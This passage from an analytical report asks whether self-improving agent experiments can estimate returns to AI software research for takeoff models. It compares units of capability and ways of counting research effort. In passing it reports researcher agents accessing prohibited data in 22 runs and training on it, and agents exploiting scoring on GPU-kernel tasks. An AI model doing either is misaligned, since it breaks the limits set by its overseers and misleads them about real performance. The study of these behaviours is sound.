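| MLE-Bench (percentile in machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (percentage improvement of research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
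| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

(The figures after ± are standard errors.)

The final version clearly beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also clearly beat the human-engineered agent in programming contests, but its lead on MLE-Bench was only about one standard error, and the two were level on FML-Bench. The large gain in weather forecasting comes from a single task with three repeats. Both evolved versions found nearly the same solution every time, whereas the other two agents found a comparable one at most once. Although none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics, the better search methods evidently carried over.

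Two changes to the scaffold stand out. The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so almost everything it tried could descend from one early draft. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it also continues the best solution under a different strategy. The starting agent also put its entire history into many of its prompts, so those prompts grew longer as it worked. The final version uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts.

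Because the budget was fixed, these gains are closer to software quality in the takeoff models. In one comparison, Srikanth and colleagues gave every agent $20 per run on ALE-Bench. The final scaffold with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858, while the original scaffold with Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1,796. The improved scaffold helped much less on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 performed about equally well with either scaffold.

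An agent selected by its score might also learn to exploit the scoring. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the agents speed up GPU programs, a type of task not used in the selection. They measured how often a program looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost most of its advantage when used to train a real model. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final version. At least on these tasks, the rewrites had not made the agent more likely to exploit the scoring.

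### CoEvoBench

The target agents in *CoEvoBench* could do very little at the start. Most of the results are for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, in a minimal scaffold. The researcher agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and three models from Chinese developers (GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-max and Kimi K3). Each had 24 hours, four Nvidia H20 GPUs, and 100 dollars to spend on a larger "teacher" model that generated training examples.

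The experimenters divided the tasks in each of five areas into three sets. The researcher agent could study the first set in full. It saw only scores for the second set and could use them to compare versions of its system. The third set stayed hidden until it submitted its final system. Each researcher agent had three runs in each area, for a total of 75 runs with this target.

The table compares the starting agent with the average result for GPT-6 Astra, the most successful researcher overall. The reference system combines the instruction-trained version of the same small model with an established scaffold.

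| Area | Starting agent | Improved by GPT-6 Astra | Reference system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.4% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| Work in a command-line terminal | 2.5% | 24.4% | 46.5% |
| Operating everyday apps | 0.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Telecom customer service | 0.6% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| Tool use and memory | 1.8% | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Weighted average | 1.1% | 31.2% | 37.4% |

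On average, GPT-6 Astra closed 83 per cent of the gap between the starting agent and the reference system. Among the other researcher agents, Claude Opus 5 averaged 24.2 per cent, GLM-5.3 12.2, Qwen3.8-max 9.4 and Kimi K3 7.9. When the experimenters repeated the comparison with a smaller target, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, GPT-6 Astra raised the average from 0.5 to 18.5 per cent, while the corresponding reference system scored 28.7.

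Unlike the other two experiments, CoEvoBench allowed changes to the weights, but most of the improvement still came from the scaffold. The experimenters separated the two contributions in 53 systems that passed an audit of how the researcher agents had worked. The new scaffolds alone raised the average score from 1.2 to 16.9 per cent, and new weights raised it to 21.8. GPT-6 Astra tried training in all six of its runs on bug fixing and terminal work, but each time the trained model did worse than the original, so it submitted the original weights.

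The audit found that the researcher agent had accessed prohibited data in 22 of the 75 runs and had trained the target on that data in six of them. The experimenters discarded the trained weights from all 22 runs before scoring. None of the 22 was a GPT-6 Astra run.

Runs under identical conditions often produced very different results. GPT-6 Astra's three runs on customer service ended at 37, 96 and 88 per cent. Its three runs on bug fixing ended at 20, 29 and 22 per cent, although repeated tests of the same finished system had a standard deviation of only one percentage point. Most of this variation therefore comes from differences between the research runs, and repeating the final test would not remove it.

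CoEvoBench also shows how far selection can inflate a score. In one run on everyday apps, GPT-6 Astra's final system solved 42 of the 51 tasks used to compare versions, but only 22 of the 51 hidden tasks. The scores from the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run come from problems that also guided selection, so they lack the check that hidden tasks provide.

### A naive estimate of r

The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine gives the simplest estimate. The calculation divides the doublings of software quality by the doublings of cumulative research effort. If the benchmark score stands for software quality, a rise from 20 to 50 per cent is a 2.5-fold improvement, or log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.32 doublings. If each iteration is one unit of research, going from 1 to 80 iterations is log₂(80) ≈ 6.32 doublings. The result is

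r ≈ 1.32 / 6.32 ≈ 0.21

An r of 0.21 is far below the historical estimates for AI software and a quarter of the 0.83 for computer chess. Taken literally, it would rule out an acceleration. If λ is 1, β is about 4.8, so after full automation each doubling of software quality would take nearly 14 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a month, the third would take almost 16 years.

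The same arithmetic gives quite different values for other results, even from the same run.

| Result | Score before and after | Doublings of the score | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% → 50.0% | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| The same scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% → 59.5% | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| The same scaffolds with o3-mini | 23.0% → 33.0% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, full Polyglot | 14.2% → 30.7% | 1.11 | 0.18 |
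| The same scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% → 36.8% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AIDE², grade on the selection tasks | 0.703 → 0.778 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The values are all well below 1, but this agreement means little because the method could hardly have produced anything else. A score that starts at 20 per cent can double only 2.3 times before it reaches 100 per cent, so even a perfect final agent would have given an r of just 0.37 after 80 iterations. In CoEvoBench, by contrast, the starting agent solved none of the tasks with everyday apps, so any success counts as an infinite number of doublings.

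To get from the run to a takeoff model, the naive estimate needs four premises.

1. The benchmark score measures software quality. For the 2.5-fold rise in the score to count as a 2.5-fold rise in A, the two must be proportional. But A usually measures efficiency, and the improved versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine used more computation than the original. Expressing the same result in another unit could change the number of doublings considerably.

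2. The number of iterations measures research input. The count gives a failed rewrite the same weight as a successful one, and ignores differences in the cost of testing. It also starts at 1, as if the first agent contained no earlier research.

3. The returns in the run persist beyond it. The run covers two weeks of changes to one scaffold around a frozen model, whereas a takeoff model applies r to all AI software over many doublings. Zhang and colleagues themselves leave open whether a longer run would have continued to bring gains.

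4. A better agent does research faster in proportion. This is the assumption E = kA. Zhang and colleagues state a weaker version as a "key assumption", namely that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by a company that took part in the research, presents this as something the results show. A control run with an unchanging researcher agent did end lower, at 39 per cent, but that does not establish proportionality.

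The premise about iterations also hides an assumption about λ. When research labour E is constant, the idea production function can be solved exactly:

A^β = A₀^β + β E^λ t

Here A₀ is software quality at the start and t is time, or the number of iterations. Once A is much larger than A₀, it grows in proportion to t^(1/β). Comparing doublings in a steady run therefore estimates 1/β, which equals r only if λ is 1. Using the λ of 0.39 from computer chess would lower the naive estimate from 0.21 to about 0.08.

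Labour was probably not constant in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent doing the rewriting was improving. If research speed rises in proportion to the score, the final agent does 2.5 times as much research per iteration as the first. The 80 iterations would then equal at most 200 iterations by the first agent, or 7.6 doublings of effort, and the naive estimate could be as low as 0.17.

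## Turning benchmark scores into units of capability

The naive estimate of 0.21 comes from treating a rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified as a 2.5-fold improvement in software quality. But the percentage of tasks solved can't keep doubling as A does in a takeoff model, and it also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains.

If one agent solves 40 of a benchmark's 200 problems and another solves 100, their scores are 20 and 50 per cent, a gap of 1.32 doublings. Adding 100 easy problems that both agents solve changes the scores to 47 and 67 per cent and shrinks the gap to 0.51 doublings. Harder tasks can increase the gap. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) tested self-improving agents on games with adjustable difficulty. In a combat game, the same rewrites raised one agent's average score from 0.597 to 1.433 (1.3 doublings) at the difficulty on which it had practised,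 and from 0.233 to 1.314 (2.5 doublings) on harder levels.

Some experimenters deal with the ceiling by dividing the gain by the distance between the starting score and a reference score. Xu and colleagues call this measure the Headroom-Closed Index, and the 83 per cent that GPT-6 Astra reached in *CoEvoBench* is a figure of the same kind. The measure makes benchmarks easier to compare, but an agent that closes the whole gap gets 100 per cent however wide the gap was. The index also becomes erratic when the starting score is close to the reference. In another of the games, an agent's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on tasks it had met before, which gave an index of −179 per cent. On new tasks from the same game, its score rose from 0.505 to 0.720, a slightly larger change, but the index was only +43 per cent.

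### The same result in other units

Odds, the number of successes per failure, have no upper limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 20 per cent of its problems to solving half, so its odds doubled twice, from 0.25 to 1. Another measure is the average number of problems an agent attempts for each one it fails, which rose from 1.25 to 2. Dividing the number of doublings in each measure by the 6.32 doublings of cumulative effort gives three different values of r.

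| Unit | Starting agent | Best version | Doublings | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 50% | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| Odds of success | 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Problems attempted per failure | 1.25 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Each unit has some merit. Odds are the basis of Elo ratings in chess. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Attempts per failure resembles the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliable machines, and it suits work in which a single mistake has serious consequences. The raw score at least suits a user who has many similar bug reports and wants to know how many the agent will fix.

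The faults in SWE-bench Verified affect the units differently. If 16 per cent of the problems were in effect unsolvable because their tests reject correct solutions, the starting agent would have failed 64 per cent of all the problems through its own errors, and the best version 34 per cent. The rate of such failures would then have halved 0.91 times instead of 0.68, and the odds of success would have doubled 2.2 times, while the score ratio would still be 2.5.

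All of these values of r are far below 1, but a unit closer to the one in takeoff models could easily give a value above 1. Takeoff models usually measure efficiency, which here means how much more computation the starting scaffold would need to match the best version, for example by attempting each problem many times. We can't calculate that factor from the two scores, but if it were 100, the run would have produced 6.6 doublings and the naive r would be 1.05.

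### How a change of unit changes r

The general rule is simple when the measured quantity is a power of the right one. Suppose that an experimenter records B = A^m. If m is 2, for instance, B quadruples each time A doubles. Substituting into the idea production function gives

dB/dt = m A^(m−1) dA/dt = m A^(m−β) E^λ = m B^(1−β/m) E^λ

The equation has the same form as before, with the same λ, but β/m has replaced β. An experimenter who fits it to the data will find returns of

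λ / (β/m) = m × λ/β = m r

The threshold for acceleration moves by the same factor. Under full automation E = kA, which in the new unit is E = k B^(1/m), and so

(1/B) dB/dt = m k^λ B^((λ−β)/m)

This growth rate rises when λ > β, as it did for A. Progress accelerates when the measured returns exceed m. If m is 2, measured returns of 1.5 correspond to a true r of 0.75, so progress slows, even though 1.5 looks like strong evidence for acceleration.

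We can therefore learn little from a measured r until we know how research labour depends on the measured quantity. When B rises by 1 per cent, research labour rises by 1/m per cent, and r/m, rather than r alone, has to exceed 1.

Computer chess shows how much an estimate of r can depend on the rate used to convert Elo points into computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. This linear rise in Elo corresponds to exponential growth of about 24 per cent a year in the odds against a fixed opponent. The paper also quotes a rule from the Deep Blue team that a tenfold increase in computing speed adds 200 points. That is about 60 points per doubling, whereas Erdil and colleagues used about 99 for Stockfish. At 60 points per doubling, Stockfish's Elo gains would represent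 1.64 times as many doublings, which would raise their estimate of r from 0.83 to 1.36.

The 99-point figure is better for Stockfish because it describes how that engine responds to computing time. In the notation above, applying the Deep Blue rule to Stockfish gives a unit with m = 1.64, and the measured 1.36 falls short of 1.64 by the same proportion as 0.83 falls short of 1. But a researcher who knew only the Deep Blue rule would have taken the 1.36 as evidence of accelerating returns.

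### Looking for acceleration directly

An experimenter could also test only whether the growth rate of a fully self-improving agent's capability rises over time, without estimating r. This test is less sensitive to a poor choice of unit, because the growth rate of A^m is always m times the growth rate of A, so both rates rise or fall together.

Logarithms and percentages don't preserve the pattern of growth rates. The table below shows one case of accelerating progress measured in four units, using the exponents from Chan and colleagues (λ−β = 0.39) and their first doubling time of 4.5 months. The logarithmic measure starts at 1 and gains 1 with each doubling of A. The benchmark score starts at 20 per cent, and its odds are proportional to A, which makes it a logistic function of log A. All figures are average continuous growth rates in per cent per month.

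| Doubling of A | A | A² | Logarithmic measure | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.4 | 30.8 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Second | 20.2 | 40.4 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Third | 26.4 | 52.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Fourth | 34.7 | 69.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 45.4 | 90.8 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Sixth | 59.5 | 119.0 | 13.2 | 4.9 |

Growth in A and A² speeds up throughout. Growth in the logarithmic measure slows for the first three doublings, then recovers slowly. Growth in the score falls from the third doubling onwards and will approach zero as the score approaches 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the agent was running out of improvements.

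Ord proves that if a quantity reaches infinity at some finite time, as A does in the equation when r is above 1, then its logarithm reaches infinity at the same time. The choice between the quantity and its logarithm therefore doesn't affect whether growth has this extreme form. It can affect whether growth is faster than exponential, since a quantity can grow that fast while its logarithm doesn't. A self-improvement run covers only a handful of doublings, so experimenters can see only the early part of the curve, where the logarithm is misleading. Ord's result doesn't hold for bounded measures.

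The choice of unit can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose that an agent fails half of its tasks and that its failure rate drops by ten percentage points every month. The number of tasks it attempts per failure rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, then becomes infinite after five months, when the agent gets every task right. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, because the infinity comes from the way progress is measured.

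### Candidate units

A usable unit must be able to double without hitting a ceiling, and it must be convertible into research labour. The table compares five candidates.

| Measure | Meaning of one doubling | Conversion into automated researchers | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference efficiency | Running the same system takes half the computation | Twice as many researchers on the same chips | The savings go into running more copies |
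| Training efficiency | Training to the same level takes half the computation | A more capable system, worth some number of extra researchers | That number grows in proportion to efficiency |
| Task time horizon | The system completes tasks that take people twice as long | None available | Data on how research output depends on the horizon |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nothing definite, since the zero point is arbitrary | Only through another unit, such as training efficiency | A stable exchange rate between points and computation |
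| Speed-up on a fixed job | The job takes half the time | Direct only if the job is running the researchers | The job makes up most of the computation they use |

Inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a trained system, converts most cleanly, because E = kA then holds exactly. Chan and colleagues show how to convert it into a number of researchers. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and they take from a benchmark of AI research tasks that a model produces about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Treating each run as one researcher's working day gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. The weakest assumption is that a run equals a day's work. But if a new scaffold gets the same research done with half the tokens, the number of researchers doubles whatever the starting figure.

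Experimenters could therefore track inference efficiency in a self-improvement run by measuring how much inference each version needs to reach a fixed score. AIDE² came close by giving every version the same budget, but it reported the scores the versions reached within that budget.

Most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency instead, and for that measure E = kA is only an assumption about what gains in capability are worth. Ho and Whitfill add that output measured as intelligence would plausibly have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make the measured r lower.

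The two kinds of efficiency haven't always improved at the same pace, though they nearly did for image recognition. According to figures Forethought collected, the efficiency of running the best image recognition systems doubled about every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, and the efficiency of training them doubled about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For language models, Forethought cites a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency and an informal estimate that the cost of running a model halves every 3.6 months. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that fall in cost, but Forethought thinks most of it comes from software.

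Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for r used a growth rate of 1.1 for training efficiency. A doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a growth rate of 2.3, which by a rough calculation would raise the estimate to 2.0. The choice between two respectable measures of efficiency therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two. Correcting for a fixed stock of experiment compute would lower the 2.0 to about 0.67, so the higher figure wouldn't settle the question either.

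A full measure of A would combine the two, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Ord treats models that count only efficiency as something of a lower bound, because they describe a growing number of AI workers of constant ability, while developers could also spend research effort on making the workers smarter.

The task time horizon has become a popular measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, defines a system's horizon as the time people need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. That is an increase of about 7.5 doublings, on a scale that in principle has no ceiling.

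But nobody has a formula for converting these doublings into an equivalent number of researchers. A system with a 12-hour horizon can take on projects that a system with a four-minute horizon can't finish, so the gain might be worth far more than 7.5 doublings of the workforce. It might also be worth less, if research depends on abilities that the tasks don't test. Ord adds that the horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures, so it could go to infinity because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

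The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still track progress after models reach the maximum score on any one of them. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't. A rise from 100 to 150 would count as 0.58 doublings, but if Epoch AI had set the zero point 50 points higher, the same rise would run from 50 to 100 and count as a full doubling. To estimate r from the index, a researcher would first have to find out how many points a doubling of training compute adds, as the Stockfish developers did for computing time. The result would measure training efficiency, so it would have the conversion problem described above.

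### Speed-ups on a fixed job

Speed is the easiest of these units to interpret. If a program does the same job in half the time, its quality has doubled, and each further halving doubles it again. The hardware limits how fast the program can get, but that limit may be far away.

Which job the experimenters time matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, in connection with advances in training efficiency. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The programs can include kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. A faster kernel shortens training for any model that uses it.

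A faster kernel shortens only part of the training. Suppose a kernel takes up 10 per cent of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. The kernel's speed has doubled once, but training time has fallen by only 5 per cent, which is 0.07 doublings of training speed. The next doubling of the kernel's speed saves only another 2.5 per cent of the original time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than 10 per cent, or 0.15 doublings. Kernel speed can therefore keep doubling long after training speed has nearly reached its limit, much as a benchmark score approaches its maximum. A takeoff model needs the figure for training, or better still for everything that determines how much research the chips can support.

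Anthropic compares its models by giving each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company warns that the size of a speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it cautions against reading the result as a real-world gain in training speed.

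The rise from 3 to 52 is 4.1 doublings in less than a year, measured across successive models that each started from the same unoptimized code. No model inherited its predecessor's faster code or worked on the code that trained it, so the rise is not the output of a self-improvement run. Mythos Preview did better because Anthropic had spent the months in between developing a better model, using its own staff and chips and the help of earlier models. An estimate of r would need that effort as the input, and the test doesn't measure it.

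In the idea production function, the training code is the software that improves, and the language model is the researcher. The test holds the starting quality A₀ fixed and changes the labour E, so it could in principle show how much better a researcher each new model is. But converting the scores also requires knowing β, which measures how quickly the code gets harder to improve. If a researcher works at a steady pace and A starts at 1, the time needed to reach a speed-up of S is proportional to S^β − 1, so how long the human researcher would need for a 52-fold speed-up depends on β.

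| β | Time for 52 times, relative to 4 times | Human hours for 52 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 25–50 |
| 1 | 17 | 68–136 |
| 2 | 180 | 720–1,440 |

Mythos Preview's work on this task was worth between half a week and most of a year of a skilled person's time, depending on β. A record of the speed-up after each hour of work, for either the human or the model, would narrow the range.

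## Counting the research effort that goes into a run

The naive estimate for the Darwin Gödel Machine treats each of its 80 iterations as one unit of research, so effort doubles 6.32 times between the first iteration and the last. Because r depends only on the number of doublings, the size of the unit doesn't matter. The run cost about $275 per iteration, and if every iteration had cost the same, counting dollars would give the same r as counting iterations. But the estimate changes if later iterations cost more, or if a lot of research had already gone into the first agent.

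### What could count as research

Takeoff models distinguish research labour from experiment compute. The quantities that experimenters record in a self-improvement run don't divide up so neatly.

| Measure | Counterpart in a takeoff model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | A bundle of labour and experiment compute | The contents of the bundle can change |
| Tokens | Labour when the researcher agent uses them, experiment compute when the target agent uses them in a test | A better model does more with each token |
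| Dollars | Labour and experiment compute, added at market prices | Prices change, and the total hides the mix |
| Wall-clock time | The time t in the equation, not the amount of research | Depends on how much work runs in parallel |
| Test runs | Experiment compute | Leaves out the work of thinking up changes |
| Human design work | Labour, most of it done before the run | Experimenters seldom record it |

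Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling research spending doesn't necessarily double the effective input, which makes dollars an imperfect common unit for research effort. In large fields, extra demand can raise prices, and the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. In a self-improvement run, the price of a language model can also fall without any change in the work it does.

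The Darwin Gödel Machine tested versions in stages, so its iterations could differ widely in cost. At about 350 dollars for 60 problems, testing a version cost roughly 60 dollars if it stopped after the first 10 problems and nearly 1,200 if it continued to 200. Only high-scoring versions reached the longest test, so expensive iterations probably became more common as the run went on. The effect on r is small, however. If the average iteration used twice as much research effort as the first, the run would contain one more doubling of effort, and the naive estimate would fall from 0.21 to 0.18.

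### Thinking and testing

A change in the mix of labour and testing is a bigger problem, because it doesn't show up in an iteration count. In AIDE², testing uses most of the compute in an iteration. To grade one rewrite, Srikanth and colleagues had to run a complete research agent several times on every selection task, each time until it had used up its budget for that task. Proposing the rewrite took so little compute by comparison that they could use a much more capable model for it. The count of 99 proposals therefore measures experiment compute at least as much as labour.

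*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) gives prices for each part of an iteration on Polyglot, one of the two benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. A rewrite by the language model GPT-5-mini cost 12 cents, and testing the new version on 50 exercises cost 6 dollars, so testing accounted for about 98 per cent of the cost of a fully tested rewrite.

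Their method, SIFT, puts a cheaper step between the two. A new version first attempts four exercises, which exposes broken code. A judge model then compares the new version's source code with that of up to ten strong earlier versions, one at a time, and picks the better of each pair. The judge isn't given benchmark tasks or results. A statistical model of the kind behind Elo ratings converts the wins and losses into a strength for each version, and SIFT uses these strengths and any test scores to choose which version to rewrite next. The 50-exercise tests start with the most promising versions and run in the background, so the search doesn't have to wait for them.

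Ten comparisons by the judge cost about 44 cents. The judge assesses ideas without testing them, so this spending counts as labour. Two runs with the same small coding model each included 30 rewrites and cost about 34 dollars, but judging took 12 per cent of the money in the run with a cheaper judge and 29 per cent in the run with GPT-5.4. A researcher who recorded only iterations, or only total dollars, would have missed this difference. The final scores were nearly the same, at 31.1 and 32.0 per cent.

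Across 50 versions, the judge's opinion of a version's strength correlated with its test score. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the judge read complete files and 0.40 when it read only lists of changes. In a search on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge noticed from the code that the version with the highest test score had a new checking routine that was switched off by default. In repeated tests on the full benchmark, that version averaged 28.1 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2, while the judge's favourite averaged 36.7. This is a single search, but it suggests that careful reading can partly replace testing, at least for scaffolds.

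SIFT started from the same agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine, used the same model to do the exercises, and raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 35.1 per cent. Fu and colleagues report 30 rewrites in one place and 20 in another, which gives a naive r of 0.27 or 0.30. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 rewrites to reach 30.7 per cent, which gives a naive r of 0.18. SIFT's higher naive r doesn't show that its returns to research were higher, because each of its iterations included extra labour from the judge, and a different model wrote the changes.

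In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed benchmark tests from the search. In each round of their method, ELITE, the agent proposes seven improvements and writes each one as a separate version of itself. It then reads all the versions that pass basic checks and combines the compatible parts into one successor. The checks test only whether the program works, not whether it has become better at its tasks.

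They compared ELITE with their own runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by how well its descendants perform. All three methods started from the same agent and used the same language model. Each score in the table is an average over three runs, but the resource figures for the two Gödel machines come from those methods' original runs. Each number of rewrites is the reported rewrites per hour multiplied by the reported hours.

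| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | 25 | 59 | 80 |
| Task attempts in tests | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Tokens | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.08 billion |
| Hours | 43 | 16 | 5 |
| Dollars | 45 | 30 | 8 |
| Score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks (60.0% at the start) | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |

ELITE used three times as much research effort as the Darwin Gödel Machine when effort is measured in rewrites, but about a thirty-sixth as much when it is measured in tokens. The ratio in dollars is different again, since a token in the ELITE runs cost about six times as much on average, presumably because providers charge different prices for text that a model reads, rereads and writes.

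The final scores are not quite comparable, because the other two methods used the same 60 tasks to guide their search. On two other benchmarks, their agents scored about the same as the starting agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Still, ELITE made substantial progress with labour alone, which is evidence that labour can replace experiment compute in this kind of work. This may not carry over to the research that matters most in takeoff models, because a capable model can often predict what a scaffold will do from its code, but predicting how good a trained model will be from the code of its training algorithm is much harder.

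An r based on iterations therefore usually measures returns when labour and testing grow together, and would still need the Cobb-Douglas correction for a fixed stock of experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill's method of estimating the size of that correction from a budget wouldn't work for self-improvement runs, because it assumes the budget is divided well, and SIFT's results suggest that earlier runs spent too much on testing.

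### Research done before the first iteration

Every run starts with an agent that already took research to build. The naive estimate treats that agent as the product of a single iteration, and correcting this can change the estimate much more than choosing whether to measure effort in dollars or iterations.

Dividing the earlier solution for constant labour, A^β = A(0)^β + βE^λ t, by A(0)^β gives

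A(t)/A(0) = (1 + t/τ)^(1/β), where τ = A(0)^β / (βE^λ)

The quantity τ (tau) is the time that the run's researcher, working at its steady pace, would have needed to build the starting software from nothing. It expresses prior effort in the same units as the run's length t, such as iterations. Over the run, cumulative effort grows by a factor of (τ + t)/τ, and software quality grows by that factor raised to the power 1/β.

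Suppose that building the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent took as much work as 80 iterations. The run then doubled cumulative effort once, from 80 to 160, while the score rose 2.5-fold, or 1.32 doublings. The naive r is now 1.3 instead of 0.2, so the same run becomes evidence for acceleration instead of against it. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of prior effort. As before, the calculation measures software quality by the score and assumes that λ is 1, so the naive r is 1/β. The last three columns show the scores that the equation predicts on the way from 20 to 50 per cent.

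| Prior effort τ, in iterations | Growth in cumulative effort | β | Naive r | Score after 20 iterations | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold | 4.80 | 0.21 | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 9-fold | 2.40 | 0.42 | 31.6% | 39.1% | 45.0% |
| 40 | 3-fold | 1.20 | 0.83 | 28.0% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| 80 | 2-fold | 0.76 | 1.32 | 26.9% | 34.2% | 41.9% |
| 320 | 1.25-fold | 0.24 | 4.11 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 40.5% |

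The naive r passes 1 when prior effort exceeds about 53 iterations.

It isn't obvious which row of the table is right. Zhang and colleagues made their first agent deliberately simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. A language model could probably write such a scaffold in a few iterations, which would put τ near the top of the table. But the agent solved 20 per cent of its problems mainly because it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the research behind that model is also prior effort. If we valued that research at, say, a billion dollars, the 22,000 dollars spent on the run would have raised cumulative effort by about 0.002 per cent, and the naive r would be around 40,000.

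That figure is not credible because it treats the scaffold and the language model as one stock of software with one history, when the run changed only the scaffold, which had hardly any research behind it. Counting only the scaffold's history doesn't solve the problem either, because the score depends on both parts. The interpretation of τ also assumes that the starting software grew from nothing under the same equation, with the same β. Erdil and colleagues note that few fields have such a history.

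Some earlier research effort enters a run through what the researcher agent already knows. The final AIDE² agent divides its effort among strategies with a formula published in 2002. Srikanth and colleagues also matched most of a sample of rejected proposals to known methods, including a 1980s method of dividing a population of solutions into separate "islands". An agent can progress quickly at first by applying published ideas to a new program, without having done the research that produced those ideas.

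### Reading prior effort off the curve

In principle, an experimenter could find τ by waiting until the growth rate had halved. The growth rate in the equation is 1/(β(τ + t)), which falls to half its initial value when t = τ, whatever β is. This also works if the output measure is a power of A, because a different power changes the exponent 1/β but not τ. It doesn't work for a score with a ceiling, because the experimenter could mistake the slowdown near 100 per cent for a small τ.

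A short run contains little of this information. While t is much smaller than τ, the solution is close to a straight line,

A(t)/A(0) ≈ 1 + t/(βτ)

and the data determine only the product βτ. A small β with a large τ then fits as well as a large β with a small τ. In the table, the predicted scores for τ = 40 and τ = 320 never differ by more than about 3.5 percentage points, although one row implies an r of 0.83 and the other an r of 4.11. Most versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got past the first test attempted 60 problems, and at a score of 35 per cent, the standard error on 60 problems is about 6 points.

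A good record might still rule out the top row, which predicts much faster early progress than the others. But the rows that are hardest to distinguish lie on both sides of r = 1. To tell them apart, a run would have to continue well beyond τ, with enough test problems or repeated runs to reduce the noise.

### Eight days against two years

In the AIDE² paper, an eight-day run produced an agent that matched or beat one that engineers at Weco had developed over two years. The ratio of the two periods is about 91, but prior effort also complicates using this ratio to measure how much faster automated research is.

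However, the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites in the run, so the eight days depended on the two years of human work before them. The starting agent built on earlier work too, since Srikanth and colleagues made it by simplifying AIDE, an earlier agent with a strong record in machine-learning contests. People also chose the selection tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

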